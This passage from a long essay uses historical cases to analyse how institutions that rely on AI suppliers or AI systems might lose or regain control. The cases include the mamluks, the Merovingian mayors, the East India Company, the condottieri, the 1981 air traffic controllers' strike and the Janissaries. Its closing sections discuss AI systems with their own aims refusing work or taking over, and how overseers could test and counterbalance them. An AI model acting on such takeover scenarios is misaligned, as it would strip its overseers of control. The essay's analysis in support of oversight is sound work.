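Wide access to AI would help citizens, but governments and companies would have it too, probably with more computing power and data. Citizens would also depend on the AI supplier, which might restrict their access during a political dispute. To see whether citizens or the state were gaining leverage, researchers would need to check both whether people with AI won more appeals against officials and exposed more corruption, and whether governments with AI broke up protests earlier and faced fewer successful challenges in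 court.

### Taxing AI use

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a charge on AI use. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and suppliers already bill customers for them. With a 10% tax, a supplier would owe the government ten cents for every dollar it charged. The companies that run the computers would check the supplier's token counts. If they could not verify a count from outside, they would apply a typical rate for that kind of model, and as a last resort they would inspect the system itself.

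One reason for such a tax is that governments get much of their revenue from work. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of national income that taxes on labour could raise:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1, the limit is 37.5% when labour receives 60% of income, and it drops to about 17% when labour's share falls to 20%.

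Each country would tax the AI used within it, so even countries without AI companies would receive some revenue. But the tax would be hard to collect from people who ran models on their own computers. It would also apply only to final consumers, because taxing businesses' use of AI could discourage investment. A bank that replaced its clerks with AI would therefore pay no tax on that use. This conflicts with one of the paper's arguments for taxing automation, that current taxes favour machines over workers.

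A token tax would replace lost revenue, but it might not restore citizens' leverage. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass it before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. This assumes that governments would keep spending the money on citizens after losing those reasons. The exemption for businesses might help, because a tax on consumers raises money only while consumers have money to spend. But if their money came mainly from the government, the government would be taxing its own payments. The Indonesian experiment also suggests that people may take little notice of a tax that suppliers collect on their behalf.

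Other proposals try to preserve people's role in decisions. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people are losing, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes requiring human deliberation on the most important government decisions, even when AI is faster, because officials who never make such decisions forget how. It also proposes constitutionally protected budgets for long-term problems. In Sahoo's simulations, milder safeguards delay an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35, but those estimates depend entirely on the model's assumptions.

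The disadvantages of requiring human decisions grow as AI improves, and a country that required them might fall behind one that did not. But governments already accept similar disadvantages. Jury trials are slow and take people away from their jobs, yet many countries keep them, partly because they do not want the state to convict people without ordinary citizens' agreement.

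## When have servants and contractors taken power from those who relied on them?

When a ruler comes to depend less on his own subjects, he usually comes to depend more on someone else. A government with automated weapons would need fewer soldiers, but it would depend on the weapons and on whoever maintained them. Long before AI, some rulers bought or hired outsiders because they distrusted their relatives and nobles, and then lost power to them. These cases are only analogies for AI systems, since everyone involved was human, though one of the contractors was a company.

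### The slave soldiers of Egypt

Al-Salih Ayyub became sultan of Egypt in 1240. His family, the Ayyubids, had divided Egypt and Syria among themselves and often fought each other, so he needed cavalry that would stay with him when he fought his relatives. Most of his troops had deserted the year before, when his uncle seized Damascus. The few who stayed were mainly mamluks, soldiers he had bought as slaves. He later employed horsemen from Central Asia, who turned on him when they were disappointed with their reward.

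Al-Salih therefore bought many more mamluks. Most were Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, where the Mongol invasions had put large numbers of captives on the market. They arrived as boys, converted to Islam, trained for years and gained their freedom, but remained in their master's service. They had no relatives in Egypt and no other patron. Al-Salih housed one regiment, the Bahriyya, with perhaps 800 to 1,000 men, on an island in the Nile.

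In June 1249 a crusade led by Louis IX of France landed in Egypt. Al-Salih died that November. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, and two senior officials hid the death while they sent for his son Turanshah, whom al-Salih had distrusted and kept far away in what is now south-eastern Turkey. Before Turanshah arrived, the crusaders broke into the town of Mansura and killed the Egyptian commander. The Bahriyya trapped them in the streets and destroyed them.

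Turanshah inherited an army that had just saved the country without him. He gave important posts to companions he had brought with him, and chroniclers report that he drunkenly sliced the tops off candles and threatened to do the same to the Bahriyya. The Bahriyya killed him on 2 May 1250.

Power had shifted to the mamluks when al-Salih died, because they were loyal to him as the man who had bought and freed them, and that loyalty did not pass to his son. Their officers made Shajar al-Durr sultan, then a mamluk named Aybak, whom she married. To placate the Ayyubid princes in Syria, they also gave the title to an Ayyubid boy of about six, but Aybak removed him within four years.

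Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517, but few sultans were safe from their own soldiers. Humphreys (2005) calls this "a truly Hobbesian world" in *The Politics of the Mamluk Sultanate*.

### The mayors of the palace

The Merovingian kings ruled the Franks, in what is now France, Belgium and western Germany, from the fifth century. Each relied on a mayor of the palace to run his household and estates. When the king was a child, the mayor often ran the government as well, and child kings became common after Dagobert I died in 639, leaving two young sons.

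A king could appoint his mayor, but he needed someone the great landowners would accept, which ruled out most possible replacements. The mayor controlled who saw the king and had a large say in who received royal land, so people who wanted land or office attached themselves to the mayor.

In about 656 a mayor named Grimoald tried to take the throne for his family. He sent the late king's son to a monastery in Ireland and made his own son king. Franks from the neighbouring kingdom, which had its own Merovingian king and nobles, captured Grimoald and executed him.

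Grimoald's nephew, Pepin of Herstal, defeated that kingdom in 687, and the office of mayor stayed in his family. His son Charles Martel commanded the army and rewarded his followers with land taken from the Church. When the king died in 737, Charles did not appoint another, and he governed without one until he died four years later. By then power had clearly shifted to the mayor, because the kingdom could run without a king as long as it had a mayor.

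The family still lacked a claim to the crown. Charles's sons faced revolts in 743 and found another Merovingian, Childeric III, to serve as king. One of those sons, Pepin the Short, later sent envoys to ask Pope Zachary whether a man without power should be called king. The pope, who had reason to want an ally against the Lombards in Italy, replied that the title should go to whoever held the power. In 751 Pepin took the throne, cut off Childeric's long hair, the mark of his royal blood, and sent him to a monastery.

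This account comes from annals written under Pepin's descendants, and some historians doubt that the exchange with the pope happened. If it did, Pepin had found another source of the legitimacy that previously only a Merovingian could give him.

### From trader to tax collector in Bengal

The East India Company had traded in Bengal since the seventeenth century, alongside French and Dutch competitors. It had permission from the nawab, who governed the province in the name of the Mughal emperor. In 1756 Nawab Siraj ud-Daulah captured the Company's base at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it and joined a plot with local bankers and one of the nawab's generals, Mir Jafar. At the battle of Plassey in June 1757, Clive's force of about 3,000 men faced a far larger army, but Mir Jafar's troops stood aside.

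After Mir Jafar became nawab, he needed soldiers to hold off rivals at home and a Mughal prince invading from the west. But he had promised the Company and its officers enormous sums for their help (Clive alone received £234,000), which left him less to spend on his own army, and his unpaid troops mutinied. He could not hire another European force instead, because the Company had defeated the French in Bengal in 1757 and the Dutch in 1759.

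When Mir Jafar fell behind with his payments in 1760, the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave it the tax revenue of three districts to pay for its troops. This was probably when the Company became more powerful than the nawab. In 1757 it had needed a general inside the nawab's army, but by 1760 it could remove a nawab and had its own income from Bengal's land.

Mir Qasim tried to regain control. He moved his capital away from Calcutta and trained a new army in European methods. He also abolished customs duties for all traders, because the Company's employees were using its exemption to undercut local merchants. War followed in 1763. The Company drove him out, restored Mir Jafar as nawab, and in 1764 defeated Mir Qasim's allies at Buxar. The next nawab had to disband most of his army and accept a chief minister the Company approved. In August 1765 the emperor gave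 the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year.

The directors in London had not planned this. They too relied on agents they could barely control, because a letter took about six months to reach India and the Company's officers there were making their own fortunes.

Both Turanshah and Mir Qasim moved against the people they depended on before they had a working replacement. The Pentagon took a similar risk when it blacklisted Anthropic while still using Claude in a war, but Anthropic had no army and had offered to help with the handover.

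### Why Milan fell to its commander and Venice did not

Italian states in the fifteenth century hired *condottieri*, commanders who brought their own soldiers under contract. Milan and Venice fought each other with such armies, and several commanders worked for both. A commander took power in Milan but not in Venice, so hiring *condottieri* cannot by itself explain the difference.

Filippo Maria Visconti, Duke of Milan, needed Francesco Sforza because few other commanders could hold off Venice. Visconti had no legitimate children, so he tied Sforza to himself by promising him marriage to his illegitimate daughter, Bianca Maria. He delayed the wedding for years while he played Sforza off against a rival commander, but the couple married in 1441, and Sforza received the city of Cremona as her dowry.

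Visconti died in August 1447, and the citizens of Milan declared a republic. Venice was already taking Milanese territory, so the republic hired Sforza. The city of Pavia then submitted to Sforza personally, which gave him another source of money and supplies. In September 1448 he crushed the Venetian army at Caravaggio. Milan's leaders were considering peace with Venice, after which they would have had little use for him. Sforza made his own agreement with Venice first, in October, and Venice promised him money and troops to help him take Milan.

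Sforza gained leverage over Milan, his employer, once he could sell his army to its enemy, Venice. Venice changed sides a year later, but by then he could continue without its help. He blockaded Milan until its people were starving, and in February 1450 a revolt opened the city to him. He became duke, and his descendants ruled Milan, with interruptions, until 1535.

Francesco Carmagnola, a commander who had come over to Venice from Milan, won a major victory in 1427 but then fought so sluggishly that the Venetian government suspected him of negotiating with his old employer. In 1432 it invited him to Venice for consultations, arrested him and had him beheaded. The execution showed other commanders that Venice could still punish them, but executions alone could not have sustained an army for generations, and Venice also relied on less drastic arrangements.

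Venetian nobles called *provveditori* travelled with the army, supervised pay and supplies, and reported home. Venice hired many captains under separate contracts, and when one died it often hired his men directly, so fewer soldiers depended on any one commander. It also kept troops on during peacetime and rewarded successful captains with estates in its territory, which they would lose if they rebelled. Bartolomeo Colleoni had twice left Venice to serve Milan, but after Venice made him captain-general in 1455, he stayed until he died twenty years later and left the republic a large part of his fortune.

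Venice was also better able to survive a commander's betrayal, because the city stands in a lagoon and its own nobles commanded its navy. In 1509, after a defeat on land, Venice lost nearly all its mainland territory within weeks, but the city itself did not fall. A commander who turned on Venice could have done great damage, but he could not have starved the city as Sforza starved Milan.

Milan was also harder to protect because its government did not outlast its ruler. Visconti had also used rival captains, gifts of land and a marriage, and he kept his throne for 35 years. Sforza took power only after Visconti's death left Milan with a new government that several of its own cities refused to obey. In Venice, nobles elected the doge, or head of state, and councils went on governing when he died, so no commander could marry into a claim to rule. These arrangements probably mattered as much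 as the supervision of the army.

### How long rulers lasted

*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares the reigns of many rulers in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500, using dates from published lists of dynasties. Reigns were about equally long in the eighth century, but European ones later became longer. In a second test, after about 1000, European rulers were also less likely to lose power through conquest or overthrow.

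Blaydes and Chaney attribute the gap partly to how rulers raised armies. European kings could not afford to fund an army themselves, so they relied on landowners who supplied their own horses and armour. This gave the landowners bargaining power, and once they had won limits on the king's power, they had less reason to overthrow him. Sultans who bought mamluks did not need local notables, who therefore had little leverage over them. On this account, the sultans were less secure because they did not depend on their own elite.

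*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) notes faults in its measure of overthrow, which comes from a handbook that counts foreign conquests as depositions but leaves out rulers who were murdered and nearly all those who died in civil wars. The killing of Turanshah would not count under that rule. Reign lengths avoid this problem because a murder ends a reign however the handbook classifies it.

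Kokkonen and Sundell propose another explanation, the rules of succession. Nobles have little reason to stay loyal to an ageing king if nobody knows who will succeed him, but a named successor may be tempted to take the throne early. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherits, so the successor is clear and usually young enough to wait. They tested this on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800.

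| | Eldest son inherits | Elites elect | Eldest brother inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed, in the handbook | 8% | 21% | 43% |
| Deposed by domestic rivals, in Kokkonen and Sundell's count | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age on taking the throne | 26.0 | 30.4 | 35.3 |

Dividing the corrected figures by the average reign gives about 0.7 depositions per 100 years of rule under primogeniture, 4.0 under election and 6.3 when brothers inherited. Part of the difference in reign length is due to age, since someone crowned at 26 can expect to live longer afterwards than someone crowned at 35.

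Primogeniture could explain why the gap persisted but not how it began, because European reigns were already getting longer centuries before primogeniture became widespread in the twelfth century. Kokkonen and Sundell, in *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, add that the Church allowed kings only one wife at a time, which left fewer possible heirs. Muslim rulers could have sons by several women, who often fought over the throne.

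The political scientist Daniel Steven Smith extended the comparison to more than 300 dynasties across Europe and Asia in *Storm from the Steppes* (2025). Rulers reigned for an average of just over 15 years where one son inherited the whole realm and about six years elsewhere. Smith argues that the cavalry warfare of the Central Asian steppe, which mamluks also practised, favoured proven adult commanders over young heirs. Dynasties that relied on such cavalry were much less likely to pass power from father to son.

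Smith also found that rulers who relied on steppe cavalry lasted about as long as other rulers without father-to-son succession. This counts against the idea that slave soldiers directly shortened reigns. They may still have done so indirectly, by making it harder for a young heir to take over.

China is a problem for the other half of Blaydes and Chaney's account, the claim that limits on royal power made rulers safer. In *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism*, Huang and Yang report that Chinese emperors became more secure between the seventh and tenth centuries without any such limits. They attribute much of this to the civil service examinations, which at their height supplied 50 to 70% of officials. In records of 12,752 candidates from a later dynasty, family background made little difference in the lower rounds, and wealth counted against candidates in the highest round. Emperors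 could therefore staff the government with people who had no independent source of power.

This kind of security could have drawbacks. Research by Yuhua Wang, described in the Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power*, found that China's longest-ruling emperors presided over weak states, while its short-lived emperors presided over strong ones. One of Wang's examples is the late Tang dynasty, when the elite deposed five of twelve emperors, so rulers' security had not risen steadily up to the tenth century.

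Historians have largely ignored Blaydes and Chaney's paper, according to Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy* (2025). Many reject the word "feudalism" because scholars have applied it to societies with almost nothing in common. The post defends the term but points out a problem with the paper's dates. Blaydes and Chaney trace the landowners' power partly to knights who charged with lances, a style of fighting that dates from the late eleventh or early twelfth century, after European reigns had begun to lengthen.

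Reign lengths are also a weak measure because they show who held the title, not who held the power. Kokkonen and Sundell count a child king as the ruler even if a regent governs for him. A king who spent twenty years signing whatever his mayor put in front of him would look very secure in such data.

The difference in reign length seems well established, but the evidence does not show that relying on slave soldiers caused it. Clear succession is a better-supported explanation, and it fits the individual cases. In Egypt and Milan, the agents took over after a death left it unclear who held authority, and the mayors gained much of their power while kings were children.

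### The delegations nobody remembers

These cases can show how a takeover happens, but we can't use them to estimate how often it happens, because people remember dramatic reversals and seldom write about a steward who ran a king's estates honestly and then retired. Ten known takeovers by hired agents would mean a risk of one in ten if rulers had delegated that much power a hundred times, but one in a thousand if they had done so ten thousand times.

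It is easy to find some cases where servants or contractors went decades or longer without taking over. Muslim rulers had used slave soldiers on a large scale since the ninth century, and al-Salih's dynasty employed mamluks from its founding by Saladin until they overthrew it some eighty years later. The Janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' slave infantry, deposed several sultans but never replaced the dynasty. French and Dutch companies traded in Bengal for decades without ever governing it. The choice of Venice as an example is also selective, because Venice is famous for having kept control for so long.

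Kokkonen and Sundell's figures do not fill this gap, because the domestic rivals they count as removing European monarchs include brothers, cousins and great nobles as well as people the monarch had hired. A proper estimate would start with every ruler who handed an army or a treasury to an agent, including those who kept power, and count how many lost power to that agent. It would also have to allow for the winners' influence on the records, since Pepin's descendants, for example, had good reason to portray the last Merovingians as useless.

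### What carries over to AI

The closest parallel to institutions and their AI suppliers is the nawabs and the East India Company, since in both cases a company sells a service that its customer cannot easily replace. Mir Jafar's payments to the Company used up the money he needed for his own army. A utility could get into a similar position if fees to its AI supplier left it unable to pay for dispatchers. But the Company had soldiers, and no court in Bengal could enforce a judgment against it. An AI supplier normally operates under a government that can fine it, regulate it or take over its equipment. It could charge a utility far too much, but it could not collect taxes or remove the utility's directors.

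The comparison is weaker when the agent is the AI system itself. Sforza wanted to found a dynasty, the mayors passed their office to their sons, and Clive wanted to go home rich. A dispatch system need not have any such ambition. Its developers can also run it through thousands of simulated emergencies and compare its behaviour in each, retrain it, or go back to an earlier version, none of which a duke could do with a general. The simulations are reliable only if the system behaves the same way in a real emergency.

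A servant's lack of family offers only limited reassurance. Al-Salih bought boys with no relatives in Egypt so that they would have no rival loyalties, and he controlled their training for years. The training seems to have kept them loyal to him until he died, but it had not prepared them to obey his heir, and they had also become loyal to each other. Developers who test whether an AI system follows its current operators' instructions should therefore also test what it does when those operators change, or when two groups both claim to be in charge. This could happen if a supplier went bankrupt or a court suspended a utility's management.

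If one copy of an AI system fails because of damaged hardware, another can take over at once. Milan could not replace Sforza this way. But Venice was safer with many captains because they had different interests and it could send one against another. Ten copies of the same model would probably share the same faults, so an institution that wanted similar protection would need systems from different developers. It would also need staff who understood the work well enough to supervise those systems, as the *provveditori* supervised the captains.

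The Merovingian kings kept the formal right to appoint their mayors of the palace, but by the time of Charles Martel they had nobody else to appoint and no soldiers to enforce the choice. Retraining or replacing an AI system also takes someone with both the authority to order it and the means to carry it out.

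## When has the dependent side kept or regained control?

When most of its air traffic controllers went on strike in August 1981, the US government had the legal authority to dismiss them and enough other people to keep planes flying. The controllers had not expected this. Airlines could not operate without air traffic control, and earlier slowdowns had won the controllers' union better pay and pensions.

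### The air traffic controllers' strike

The union wanted a $10,000 raise for every controller, a four-day week and full retirement benefits after 20 years. *More Than a Labor Dispute*, by Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz, puts the cost of the union's demands at $770 million. The government had offered $40 million. Nearly 13,000 controllers walked out on 3 August. Federal law forbade them to strike, and President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. About 1,650 did, and he dismissed the other 11,350.

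The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines had prepared detailed strike plans long before the air traffic controllers walked out. Within two days, traffic was back to 75% of its normal level, according to ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*. About 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had stayed at work and 900 military controllers handled it, often working sixty hours a week. Supervisors had generally been controllers themselves, so they could take over a radar screen the same morning.

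The FAA also reduced the workload by limiting flights. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Air Traffic Control System* put capacity after the strike at 75 to 83% of the airlines' earlier schedules, and found that the FAA had not compromised its basic procedures.

Rebuilding the workforce took far longer. In *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities*, McLure (1986) testified for the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, that the number of fully qualified controllers had fallen from 13,200 to 3,400 and was still only 8,300 four years later. Before the strike, controllers had needed four to five years to qualify. The government roughly halved that time by waiving a rule on time in each grade, but only 58% of new recruits passed the training academy. The FAA lifted its last special limits on flights in December 1983.

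GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues* (1987) reported that fewer controllers were still handling considerably more traffic than before the strike. In 1991 the FAA was 4% short of its overall staffing goal, but GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) found that some of the country's busiest facilities were still well below standard. Full recovery therefore took at least ten years.

A union magazine's account, *Getting Organized* (Callahan 2021), reports that training the replacements cost taxpayers $2 billion. That is almost four times the $534 million that separated the two sides' proposals when the strike began. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the government, because higher pay would have continued after the contract ended and other federal workers would have asked for the same. The airlines also lost about $1 billion a month at first. These sums leave out the effect on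 travellers' safety, and in 1986 GAO concluded in *Aviation Safety* that the system was not as safe as before the strike.

### Oil companies and the countries that owned the oil

The FAA could replace its controllers at once because it already had people who knew the work. Most oil-producing countries had no such people when they first dealt with foreign companies. In 1901 the Shah of Persia gave a British investor, William Knox D'Arcy, a 60-year right to look for oil in most of the country in return for 16% of the profits. Persia had no drilling rigs or petroleum engineers, and D'Arcy could have invested elsewhere. His drillers took seven years to find oil in useful amounts. After that, the company had wells, a pipeline and a refinery that it could not move.

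The economist Raymond Vernon called this pattern the obsolescing bargain. A company can demand generous terms before it invests, because the country needs its money and expertise. Once the company has drilled its wells, it can't leave without losing them, and local people gradually learn to run them. The government can then impose new conditions, ranging from higher taxes to taking over the company's assets (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004).

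Iran, formerly known as Persia, had the wells in its territory but still depended on foreign companies to sell its oil. It nationalised its oil industry in 1951, but it had few tankers, and the large oil companies refused to handle its oil. Exports nearly stopped for about three years. Britain and the United States helped to overthrow the prime minister in 1953, and the next year a group of Western companies began running the oil fields and taking half the profits. Mexico had also faced a boycott after nationalising its oil in 1938. Stephen Kobrin argued in *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization* that these two episodes discouraged other governments from nationalising their oil by showing how much power the companies still had.

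By 1970 the producing countries had more engineers of their own, world demand was rising quickly, and smaller oil companies were competing with the established ones. That year Libya ordered one of the smaller companies, Occidental Petroleum, to cut its production until it accepted better terms for the government. Occidental, which got nearly all its non-U.S. oil from Libya, asked the company now known as ExxonMobil for replacement oil at close to cost. ExxonMobil refused, and Occidental gave in. Other companies soon accepted similar terms.

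Algeria, Iraq, Venezuela and other countries nationalised much or all of their oil industries over the next six years. Saudi Arabia, which had signed its first agreement with an American company in 1933, bought out its foreign partners in stages and finished in 1980. According to Mahdavi (2014), state companies controlled between 73% and 95% of the world's oil reserves by 2012, and most of those companies dated from the nationalisations of the 1970s.

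Vernon's idea works less well outside oil and mining. Eden and colleagues report much weaker results for manufacturers and for rich host countries, and say many scholars think the model is no longer useful. Andersson notes that nearly all countries stopped nationalising foreign companies within about five years of the mid-1970s, although the model implies that governments should have kept getting stronger. Even at the peak, governments in developing countries took over fewer than 5% of foreign-owned firms. Paltseva, Toews and Troya Martinez (2023) think companies protected themselves partly by delaying some investment, so that a government that seized the first wells would lose the later ones.

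An AI supplier probably has more in common with a manufacturer than with an oil company. An oil well keeps producing after the drillers leave, but a dispatch system needs updates as the grid changes and as rivals' models improve. The supplier keeps its leverage because it can withhold those updates. The utility would gain leverage over time, as the oil states did, only if its own engineers learned to maintain the system.

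### Europe and Russian gas

For decades Russia supplied 35–45% of the European Union's gas, according to the EU agency for energy regulators (ACER, 2026). In 2021 the state-controlled company Gazprom stopped selling more gas than its contracts required and was slow to refill its European storage sites. Deliveries fell sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so Europe had to find other supplies before it was ready.

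By September 2023, about a year and a half later, Russia's share had fallen to 13 or 14%. The Council of the EU's *Where does the EU's gas come from?* gives the following import figures, in billions of cubic metres.

| Supplier | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | More than 150 | 36.0 |
| Norway | 79.5 | 89.3 |
| United States | 18.9 | 75.6 |

Russia provided about 12% of the EU's imported gas in 2025. Extra gas from Norway and the United States replaced a little over half of what Europe had lost. Most of the remaining gap closed because European demand fell by more than 19% between 2021 and 2024.

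American gas arrives by ship as liquefied natural gas (LNG), which needs special terminals. Germany had none when the war began and opened its first in December 2022.

The change was expensive. Europe's benchmark gas price was mostly below €30 per megawatt-hour in the 2010s but briefly passed €300 in August 2022. It averaged about €35 in 2024, still well above its usual level before the crisis. The think tank Bruegel estimated that European governments set aside about €650 billion to protect households and companies from high energy prices.

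Europe has still not stopped buying Russian gas. Imports rose in the first five months of 2026, by 7% through pipelines and 11% by ship. ACER thinks buyers were probably bringing deliveries forward before new restrictions and looking for more gas after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The EU will ban Russian LNG from 1 January 2027 and pipeline gas that autumn. It spent €10.2 billion on gas from the Russian Arctic ahead of the LNG ban, according to Euronews' *EU spends €10.2 billion on Russian Arctic gas ahead of import ban* (2026). If the bans hold, ending these imports will have taken more than five and a half years from the invasion of Ukraine.

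### Why the side that can redirect faster has the advantage

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade gives a country power over its partner because either country can stop trading. The extent of that power depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and how long and painful adjusting to its loss would be.

Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours to the south-east. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, but that trade was less than 2% of Germany's total. If it stopped, both countries would lose the same volume of trade, but Germany could easily buy tobacco and fruit elsewhere, much sooner than Bulgaria could find new customers for most of its exports.

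The same reasoning helps explain what happened to Gazprom. In the first half of 2022 it made record profits because higher prices more than made up for lower sales. Europe then found other suppliers, and Gazprom couldn't redirect the gas to China because no pipeline ran there from its largest fields in western Siberia. In 2023 the company reported its first annual loss in more than twenty years. Russia's oil exporters did much better because tankers can be rerouted, and within months they were selling much of the oil Europe had stopped buying to India and China.

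Most of the striking controllers also could use their skill only by getting their old jobs back, because the government employed nearly all the air traffic controllers in the country. The government needed them badly in August 1981, but it depended on them less each month as it trained replacements.

Hirschman's reasoning also applies to Europe's new suppliers. The United States now provides about 26% of the EU's imported gas and almost 58% of its LNG. An American cutoff would be less dangerous than a Russian one was in 2022, because a terminal that receives American gas can also receive gas from Qatar or Nigeria. But the closure of the Strait of Hormuz showed that such alternatives can disappear too.

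### How the sultan got rid of the Janissaries

The Ottoman sultans took more than two centuries to escape their dependence on the Janissaries, the slave infantry they had created in the fourteenth century. In 1622 Janissaries overthrew and killed Osman II, who was believed to want to replace them with a new army. By the early 1800s many Janissaries were shopkeepers and craftsmen who drew army pay. About 110,000 people received that pay in 1817–18, and far fewer ever went to war. But a British observer quoted by EBSCO called them the "only professional soldiers" in the Ottoman army in 1799. They could also bring thousands of armed men onto the streets of the capital.

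Selim III tried to solve the problem by training a separate infantry force in the European style. In 1807 the Janissaries and the guards of the forts along the Bosphorus revolted, with help from senior palace officials. They deposed Selim, killed leading reformers and ended the programme.

Mahmud II became sultan in 1808, and his chief minister immediately began forming another new military force. The Janissaries killed the minister that November and besieged the palace. Mahmud had only 4,000 to 5,000 loyal troops, and the artillery corps sided with the rebels. He survived partly because the Janissaries needed a sultan, and he had his half-brother killed during the fighting, which left him as the last adult man in the dynasty. They still forced him to abandon the new troops.

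Mahmud then spent 18 years improving his position. He expanded the artillery to more than 14,000 men, paid them better and put officers he trusted in command. He removed capable Janissary officers or won them over, and he avoided fights he might lose. When Janissaries killed their own commander in 1815 for trying to discipline them, he did nothing. Historians disagree about whether he was following a long-term plan or acted when an opportunity arose.

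In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II ordered the creation of new infantry companies within the Janissary corps, and within weeks the Janissaries rebelled. This time the artillery refused to join them. Civilians answered the sultan's call to arms, and his troops shelled the Janissaries' barracks until they caught fire. By late afternoon on 15 June, Mahmud had won the battle for the capital.

Mahmud's artillery could defeat the Janissaries in Istanbul but not replace a whole army. He began building a new one at once, but it was still too small and poorly trained when Russia invaded in 1828. The next year Russian troops took Edirne, the last major city before the capital, and Mahmud had to accept an independent Greece and pay a huge indemnity. After the governor of Egypt destroyed another of his armies in 1832, he had to let some 14,000 Russian soldiers camp beside the capital to protect it, so for a time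 he depended on his old enemy. The Janissaries had performed poorly in earlier wars, so it is hard to say how much better he would have done with them. According to Sunar, Mahmud continued to fear them and urged his officials to watch for Janissary plots long after his victory.

### Using one armed force to check another

Mahmud had used the artillery to balance the Janissaries. Political scientists call this counterbalancing, which means keeping rival armed forces so that none can seize power. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) tested how well it works using 16 case studies and data on many countries' security forces over time. A later book by De Bruin draws on data from 100 countries, according to New Books Network.

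Coups were less likely to succeed in countries with counterbalancing, but coup attempts were no less common. Attempts became more likely in the year after a government created a new security force. De Bruin (2020), in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, attributes this partly to resentment in the regular army. An army that expects to lose money and influence to a rival also has a reason to act while it is still stronger. The two forces may also fight each other for months, turning a failed coup into a civil war.

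The Ottoman revolts fit these findings well. New troops provoked the Janissaries in 1807, 1808 and 1826, but the revolts differed in whether anyone with enough cannon would fight for the sultan. De Bruin similarly found that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup, and less by making it harder for different forces to coordinate.

A ruler is therefore at greatest risk just after he starts building a replacement force, when it is visible enough to alarm the existing force but too weak to defend him. Another researcher, who reviewed the book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, agreed that counterbalancing does little to prevent coup attempts, but wanted to see whether its effect on whether those attempts succeed held up under other measures.

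### Would an institution that relies on AI manage it?

The successful challengers all had something to rely on until a full replacement was ready. The FAA had its supervisors, Europe had stored gas and could burn less, and Mahmud had his artillery. In the failed attempts, Iran had no way to sell its oil in 1951, and Mahmud had too few loyal soldiers in 1808. These failures came from the same histories as the successes and lacked what the successes had, which is some evidence for this explanation. However, four well-known cases cannot show how often such attempts succeed.

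A utility that had let its dispatchers go would have nobody like the FAA's supervisors to step in. Reducing the workload would also help little, because a grid with half its customers switched off still needs someone to balance it every minute, whereas halving the number of flights lets fewer controllers cope. A supplier with fifty other utilities as customers would lose little if one left, which makes it more like Russia's oil exporters than Gazprom.

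A hospital whose doctors still practised without AI would be in a much better position. It could postpone routine operations while it changed suppliers, much as the FAA limited flights. The Pentagon was in a similar position when it left Anthropic, because its staff could still do the work.

Replacing one AI system with another could be much faster than training controllers. Once engineers have a system that suits a utility's grid, they can install it in every control room. Most of the delay would come from adapting and testing the system and getting a regulator's approval, and the utility could do much of that in advance, for instance by using several AI suppliers. Going back to human dispatchers could take as long as the FAA's recovery if the utility had to train most of them from scratch.

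Cost might stop an institution from resisting its supplier even when it had a replacement. Reagan's government could justify spending $2 billion to discourage strikes by other federal workers for years. A single utility that spent heavily to defeat its supplier would get only a small part of the benefit, because every other customer would gain from the example without paying for it. The utility would probably accept a price rise unless other utilities or the government shared the cost of resisting.

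The Janissaries' reaction to new troops also suggests that a supplier that learns its customer is preparing a replacement may raise its price or become less helpful while the customer still needs it. Courts and contracts limit what a supplier can do, whereas only force restrained the Janissaries. A customer can reduce the risk further by having its replacement ready before the contract is due for renewal.

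If an AI system had aims of its own, the comparison with rival armies would be closer, though still only an analogy. An institution might keep a second system to take over if the first stopped work. De Bruin's results suggest that preventing the two from communicating would matter less than making sure the second had no reason to support the first. Soldiers often resist a coup because they expect to lose their position if it succeeds. The second system might have no position to lose, so its developers would have to test whether it would take over when the first refused to work.

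## Why does an expected shift in power make agreements hard to keep?

A sultan forming new troops could have promised to keep paying the Janissaries afterwards. They had little reason to believe him, since he could stop once he no longer needed them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A party that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to terms it agreed to while weaker.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used the idea to explain why states fight wars that leave both worse off. War destroys lives and wealth, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer. They may fail to reach it because each hides its real strength or determination in the hope of better terms, or because neither can trust the other to keep the deal. Lack of trust can prevent a deal even if they understand each other perfectly and neither is especially greedy.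 A declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared that Russia would push harder in the Balkans as its army grew. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made Germany more willing to risk a world war.

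### A gain that both sides lose

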